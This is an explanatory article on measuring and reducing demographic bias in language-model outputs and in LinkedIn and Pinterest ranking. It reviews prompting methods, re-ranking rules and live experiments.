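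The main audit shows that varied profiles can still be stereotyped. GPT-5 used 1,128 different descriptions of ethnicity and 1,384 occupations, while GPT-4o used 57 and 334. But GPT-5 had an average bias score of 0.95, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o, the lowest of all the models. These scores use a rescaled version of V, on which anything above 1 counts as very high. Less variety doesn't reliably mean less bias either, since Mistral Medium used only 18 descriptions of ethnicity and scored 0.89. At least 85% of the nurses in every model's profiles were women, and all of GPT-4.1 nano's were.

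### Bias that survives a change of prompt

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found a similar persistence in a more constrained task. They used WinoBias sentences, in which a model must decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than female. They measured this first from the model's raw probabilities, then with the task posed as a multiple-choice question.

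Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models (two versions of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and a small Mistral model). The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt and varied their number, their balance and how stereotyped they were. They also tried several debiasing prompts. Some worked in particular cases, but none consistently reduced the transfer of bias across models, tasks and groups.

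The bias can still shrink without lowering the correlation. In the larger Llama model, asking the question directly reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation shows that the same occupations still leaned male or female. A better prompt may therefore not replace a stereotyped pattern with an even one.

More elaborate prompts can still reduce bias in question answering. In Chen, Luo and colleagues' *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model answers as a member of each of two contrasting groups and as a neutral member of the public. It revises these answers over three rounds, then drops the roles and gives a final answer. On the BBQ questions where the right answer is "unknown", this method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.1% to 90.5%, while a plain instruction to avoid bias raised it only to 62.2%. On the questions with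 a definite answer, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6% with the three roles and to 88.1% with the plain instruction.

This is a real gain in fairness but not in variety, since every open question has the same right answer.

### Collective critiques and self-voting

Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, worked on lists of real people. When they asked Flan-PaLM, a large Google model, to recommend a few chief executives to follow, it named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. Their method has the model criticise and rewrite such a list:

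1. The model writes its ordinary answer.
2. A second prompt tells it to "identify ways in which it lacks diversity" and suggest an improvement. The program runs this prompt five times. One critique might point out that the list has no women, another that everyone on it is white.
3. The program puts all the critiques into one prompt and has the model rewrite the list to address them, again five times.
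4. The model sees the five new lists and chooses the one that is most diverse and best answers the question. The program repeats this vote and returns the list with the most votes.

A winning list of three men and one woman has a gender entropy of 0.81 bits, up from 0. Lahoti and colleagues calculated gender entropy for each reply and averaged it over requests covering 105 professions. The table also gives the share of replies that named anyone.

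| Method | Gender entropy | Ethnicity entropy | Replies that named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.02 | 0.04 | 26% |
| Instruction to write an answer that "has diversity" | 0.03 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Five example answers | 0.25 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Critiques and voting | 0.33 | 0.76 | 93% |
| Critiques and voting, with five examples | 0.49 | 1.08 | 96% |

The plain instruction had almost no effect, while the critiques seem to have increased gender entropy about sixteenfold. But much of that increase reflects how the researchers scored replies that named nobody. The model might answer only "Yes" when asked whether it could name some chief executives, and the researchers gave such replies an entropy of zero. Among replies that named people, gender entropy rose from about 0.08 to 0.35 and ethnicity entropy from about 0.15 to 0.82. Both increases are still large, at roughly fivefold.

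The lists were still far from balanced. Critiques and voting without examples gave an average gender entropy about half that of a list of four men and one woman, which is 0.72. For diversity, 89.5% of human ratings favoured the new lists over the ordinary ones.

Giving the model five example answers varied ethnicity about as well as the critiques did, and took only one reply instead of about 16. But when the user asked for female musicians, the model with example answers was the most likely to include people who weren't women. With critiques, the model mostly followed the request and still varied the musicians' ethnicity. The example answers also did little for questions about culture, such as favourite cities, where the critiques still helped.

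Most of the benefit came from collecting several critiques, and a smaller part came from the vote. Lahoti and colleagues tested only one model and warn that smaller models may be worse at criticising themselves.

Their measure covers variety only within a single reply. If every user who asked about chief executives received the same list of two women and two men, each list would be balanced by gender, but there would be no variety between replies.

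### Verbalized sampling

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to increase overall output diversity. They think post-trained models favour one typical answer partly because human raters prefer familiar text. To counter this, they ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each.

In one example, the user asks for a short story about a bear, and the system prompt tells the model to write five possible responses, each followed by a probability. The system prompt can ask for a random sample of everything the model might write, or only for unusual responses with probabilities below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the answers more varied.

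In poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking for one at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list without probabilities gave nearly all of the benefit for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities mattered. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less so in larger models.

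More varied stories don't necessarily have a better balance of men and women. Zhang and colleagues show three ordinary stories that begin "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and a man called Liam is looking for her. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from an old friend, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ who collapses at his turntables. These stories are far more varied, but the only characters named in the published excerpts are two men, the friend Mark and the DJ Frankie. Three chosen examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that stories can become more varied while naming fewer women.

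The method may also preserve some skews, because Zhang and colleagues intend it to recover the range of answers that the model learned before preference training. When they asked for US states, the probabilities the model stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. If most bears in that text are male, a faithful sample of bear stories will have mostly male bears, and a user who wants an even split has to ask for one.

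### One list and many separate replies

Whether asking for an even split works depends on whether the model writes all the answers in one reply. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o target distributions such as 70% A and 30% B. In one version, the model gave one answer to each of 200 requests. In another, it wrote a list of answers in one reply.

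Across five tasks, an average of 52% of answers would have had to change to match the target when they were requested separately, compared with 3% when they were requested as a list. Asking for the probabilities directly, as verbalized sampling does, also gave 3%. With the 70–30 target, all 200 separate requests returned A.

When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are part of its input, so after seven As it can make the next answer a B. When each answer is a separate reply, as with DALL·E 3's pictures of single people, variety depends on random choice, which chat models are bad at. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases. With 42 ruled out, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. Banning a stereotyped character might likewise lead a model to repeat a different one.

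Rewording the request hardly helped. Jang and colleagues named the bias in the prompt, gave examples and had the model reason step by step, but at least 43% of the answers would still have had to change to match the target. Five other families of models also picked some numbers too often. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes reducing this bias by having the model write a random string, then use it to choose an answer. This may not work well, because when Jang and colleagues had the model follow a sampling procedure within its reply, its answers were still 48% away from the target.

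This explains much of the conflict between the studies. Lahoti and colleagues judged each list by itself, and a model given a whole list can make it more varied. The animal stories came from separate requests, so the model couldn't balance a male bear in one story with a female bear in another.

The persona audit is only an apparent exception. Its models wrote 20 profiles at a time, and the instruction still failed. A model can balance gender within a list, but it in effect chooses the nurse's gender separately for each list. At 20 profiles per list, 10,000 profiles take about 500 lists. Suppose every list has ten women and ten men, and its only nurse is always a woman. Each list looks balanced, but together they contain 500 female nurses and no male ones.

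A developer can use a list to vary what different users receive. The model could write five bear stories for each request, and a random number generator could pick one to show. If two of the five bears are female, 40% of users will get a female bear. The drawback is that the model has to write five stories for every one that someone reads.

Changing the request from one user to the next takes less computation. In simulated surveys, Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and varied the wording of the question, which brought the results 21% closer to those of real people. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) uses the same professions as Lahoti and colleagues and reports more demographic variety when the requests draw on several languages. Neither method lets the developer set each group's share of the outputs.

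If developers have a target mix of characters in mind, their program can make the random choice instead of leaving it to the model, as Fair Diffusion does for pictures. GPT-4o followed an instruction to give one fixed answer every time, so a storytelling app could flip a coin for each request and add "the bear is female" or "the bear is male" to the prompt.

The coin would decide only the bear's gender, but the added word could also affect the rest of the story. If the female bears mostly stayed at home while the male bears went to the river, the app would have more female characters but would stereotype them. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) describes a related effect in stories written for a particular child, and warns that gender cues can link some children to certain possibilities and make others less visible.

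## Re-ranking search results and recommendations: LinkedIn and Pinterest

A search engine or recommendation feed finds far more items than it can show, so its developer can change who appears by reordering the items, without changing the model that scores them. LinkedIn and Pinterest have both done this and tested the results on their users.

### LinkedIn's rule

Recruiters use LinkedIn's Talent Search to find job candidates. The system retrieves the members who match the recruiter's criteria, and a model scores them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that re-orders the scored list so that women and men appear in their target shares throughout the list.

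If a group's target share is p, the number of its members in the first k places has to satisfy

⌊p · k⌋ ≤ number ≤ ⌈p · k⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. The program fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's best-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the best-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

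Suppose the target is 40% women, and the ten highest scores belong to eight men and two women, who rank fifth and ninth. The new top ten looks like this:

| Place | Minimum number of women | Women placed so far | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, previously 1st |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Man, previously 2nd |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Woman, previously 5th |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Man, previously 3rd |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Woman, previously 9th |
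| 6 | 2 | 2 | Man, previously 4th |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Man, previously 6th |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | Woman from below the top ten |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | Man, previously 7th |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | Woman from below the top ten |

Two men drop out of the top ten, and the order within each gender stays the same. The rule does not guarantee a woman either of the first two places, because 40% of two rounds down to zero. With a target of 10%, the first woman might not appear until tenth place.

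LinkedIn sets the target separately for each search, using the gender mix of everyone who matches the criteria. If 48,000 women and 32,000 men match, the target is 60% women. If one in ten matching welders is a woman, a list with one woman in ten counts as representative. The rule therefore corrects a skew that the scoring model adds but keeps any skew in who matches the search.

The greedy rule can also fail to meet the minimums when there are more than three groups. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% each and two have 10% each, and the two best candidates come from the small groups. They take the first two places. Both large groups are then due their first member in third place, but only one of them can have it. Combining two genders with two age ranges would be enough to make four groups. Geyik and colleagues give another algorithm that always meets the minimums, but LinkedIn used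 the greedy rule for gender because it was simple and lost the least relevance in simulations.

### The test on recruiters

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. A search counted as representative if every group met its minimum at every place in the ranking. The program enforces this same condition, so the increase mostly confirms that the program worked.

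LinkedIn also measured MinSkew, the logarithm of the ratio of the worst-off group's share of the list to its target share. It is zero when the two shares match. In the first 100 places, average MinSkew rose from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, as in the paper's definition, the worst-off group's share rose from 77% of its target to 99%. However, the paper's worked example uses base-10 logarithms, which would put the starting point at 55%.

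The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. This suggests that re-ranking didn't make the search less useful to recruiters. LinkedIn extended re-ranking to all recruiters, but the paper doesn't report whether women received more of the messages or more jobs, and a list can become more representative without changing whom recruiters contact.

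### An outside audit in 2025

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, found less even gender representation at the top of the list. They collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and inferred gender mainly from first names. Where they could retrieve most or all of the list, women nearly always had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap mostly closed by places 75 to 100.

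Average MinSkew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's published −0.011 at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. LinkedIn's figure comes from the first 100 places, so it is a strict standard for a page of 25. If 23% of the matching candidates are women, the rule guarantees only five women in 25 places, and having exactly five gives a MinSkew of −0.14. Behzad and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the best score possible with whole numbers of people, and a gap remained at the very top of the results. But the rule guarantees only the rounded-down number, so its results can fall short of the best possible score even when it works as designed.

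The auditors think LinkedIn probably still re-ranks by gender, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, because the gap shrinks in any ranking as the list approaches the full pool, and six of the eight searches with the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates. The auditors also had to use Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within three connections of the account holder, so recruiters with full access may see different results.

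When researchers repeated searches over five days, women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 places. Re-ranking each list separately does nothing to prevent this.

Extending the rule to race would require labels that LinkedIn mostly lacks. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn has developed a way to estimate group totals from surnames, locations and these statements without storing a label for anyone. That works for measuring bias, but the greedy rule requires a group label for each candidate. Guessed labels can be unreliable. Even with only two categories, white and other, the guesses made by the auditors' software matched human annotators' labels 72% of the time.

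### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest, where people search for and save pictures called Pins, labels the pictures rather than its users. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how a vision model sorts Pins that show skin into four ranges of skin tone. Pinterest's *Powering Inclusive Search & Recommendations with Our New Visual Skin Tone Model* mentions shadows and lighting as difficulties. Pinterest stores the labels in advance and uses them only for requests where skin tone seems relevant, which include fashion and beauty but not home decor.

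The main diversity measure is the share of requests where all four ranges appear near the top, usually in the first ten Pins that show skin. This test is lenient, because seven Pins from the lightest range and one from each of the others would pass.

Pinterest's earliest method, round robin, takes the best remaining Pin from each range in turn. It makes the list more balanced but largely ignores how much Pins differ in relevance. Pinterest later replaced it with a determinantal point process (DPP), which physicists first used to describe particles that repel each other.

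### The determinant for two Pins

A DPP scores a set of items by both their relevance and how different they are. For two Pins with relevance u₁ and u₂ and similarity s, let q₁ = exp(θu₁) and q₂ = exp(θu₂), where θ sets the weight of relevance. The program builds the table

| | Pin 1 | Pin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin 1 | q₁² | q₁q₂s |
| Pin 2 | q₁q₂s | q₂² |

and computes its determinant, the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other:

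det = q₁²q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

The part before the bracket raises the score for relevant Pins, and the bracket lowers it for similar ones. A pair with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99% of the score it would have at zero similarity. At 0.95 it keeps about 10%, and two identical Pins score zero however relevant they are.

Suppose one Pin is already on the list. Candidate A has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 to that Pin, while candidate B has a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2. For each candidate, the program compares

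2θu + ln(1 − s²)

With θ at 1, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.96, so B ranks higher because it is more different, even though it is less relevant. With θ at 5, A ranks higher, with 7.34 to B's 4.96. Checking every possible set of Pins would take too long, so the program adds one Pin at a time and compares it only with the last few. The same skin tone can therefore appear again further down the list.

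s alone determines which pictures count as near-duplicates. Pinterest bases s on skin tone here, so two photographs of the same dress can count as very different if the models have different skin tones, while pictures of a wedding dress and a raincoat count as alike if the models' skin tones match. The formula can make the output more diverse overall if s compares whole pictures, but Pinterest uses it here to balance groups.

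### Finding enough Pins to re-rank

Re-ranking can't show Pins that the system never retrieved. Pinterest first narrows billions of Pins down to hundreds or thousands, and darker skin tones may be nearly absent from what remains. Silva and colleagues describe three remedies for different parts of the service:

- For new users' home feeds, the system retrieves up to twice as many Pins as it needs, then picks from each skin tone in turn.
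- For product recommendations, many computers search parts of the collection in parallel and pass on their best matches. The system keeps a separate shortlist for each skin tone, so that good matches don't drop out when it merges the results.
- For text searches, the system can require a minimum share of the retrieved Pins to come from a particular range.

None of these can help if Pinterest has too few suitable pictures in its collection.

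### Results on three parts of the service

Silva and colleagues tested these changes on live users between 2020 and 2023. Each experimental group had a few million users for search and product recommendations, and hundreds of thousands for new users' home feeds. The diversity column gives the relative change in the share of requests whose results included all four ranges.

| Part of the service | Change tested | Diversity | Engagement |
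|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Round robin, compared with no diversification | +250% | Rose |
| Search | DPP instead of round robin | Little change | Rose |
| Search | Diversified retrieval added | +14% | Rose |
| Product recommendations | Round robin, compared with no diversification | +270% | No clear change |
| Product recommendations | DPP instead of round robin | Fell slightly | Clicks and saves rose by over 5% |
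| Product recommendations | Diversified retrieval added | About +1% | Not reported |
| New users' home feed | Round robin, compared with no diversification | +650% | No clear change |
| New users' home feed | Diversified retrieval added | +63% | Not reported |

The paper doesn't give the shares behind these percentages. A 650% rise means 7.5 times as many requests passed the test, so at most about 13% of new users' feeds can have passed before. The share afterwards could still be low.

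Re-ranking produced the largest gains, and diversified retrieval added much less in search and product recommendations. When Pinterest replaced round robin, which enforces strict balance, with DPP in product recommendations, diversity fell slightly and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%.

### What people saved

A later experiment, reported in *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025), measured what people chose as well as what they saw. It covered about 639,000 users in six countries who looked at fashion Pins in spring 2023. The trial was registered two years after it ended (*Inclusive Platform Design*, Kumar, Silva and Singh, 2025), so the registration can't show which outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

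With DPP, all four skin tone ranges appeared in the first 20 suggestions three times as often. The share of suggestions from the two darker ranges rose by about a third, though lighter skin still accounted for over 70%. Users saved about 15% more of the darker-range Pins. Total saves rose by 0.5%, with a margin of error from about -3% to +4%, so a small drop remains possible.

The paper argues that users saved more of these Pins because they wanted them, not just because they saw them more often. The overall figures only partly support this. If people saw 33% more darker-range Pins and saved 15% more, the share they saved fell by about 13%. The paper reports that this share rose when measured request by request, which is hard to reconcile with the overall fall unless a few very active users dominate the totals. The better evidence is that total saves rose by 11% among people who had already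 seen varied skin tones and often saved darker-range Pins.

Nine months after the launch, users were still saving Pins with a wider range of skin tones than they had before. By then Pinterest had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed.

A second experiment, with about 838,000 users, shows that balancing one attribute does little to balance another. All of them already received suggestions balanced by skin tone. When Pinterest also balanced body types for half of them, Pins showing the two larger of its four body types appeared three times as often. Total saves again hardly changed. Adding an attribute also means labelling the collection again, and Pinterest says it has identified body types in over 3.5 billion images.

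### Variety on the home feed since 2025

On its general home feed, Pinterest has used DPP since 2021 for a different purpose, to keep people from repeatedly seeing the same kind of content. He, He and colleagues describe this in *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed*, a 2026 post on the company's engineering blog. When Pinterest removed DPP, people saved more Pins on the first day but fewer by the second week, and a measure of time spent fell by over 2% after the first week. An experiment of only a few days could have led Pinterest to drop a feature that benefited its users.

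In early 2025, Pinterest replaced DPP on this feed with sliding spectrum decomposition, a method from *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The program finds the main themes or styles within a moving window of Pins and lowers the scores of Pins whose themes or styles it has already shown a lot. This takes less computation than DPP, so Pinterest could compare Pins by their images, text and links to other Pins at once.

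He and colleagues don't list skin tone or body type among the signals for this comparison, so a feed that moves from kitchens to hairstyles to hiking boots would count as varied even if everyone in it looked alike.
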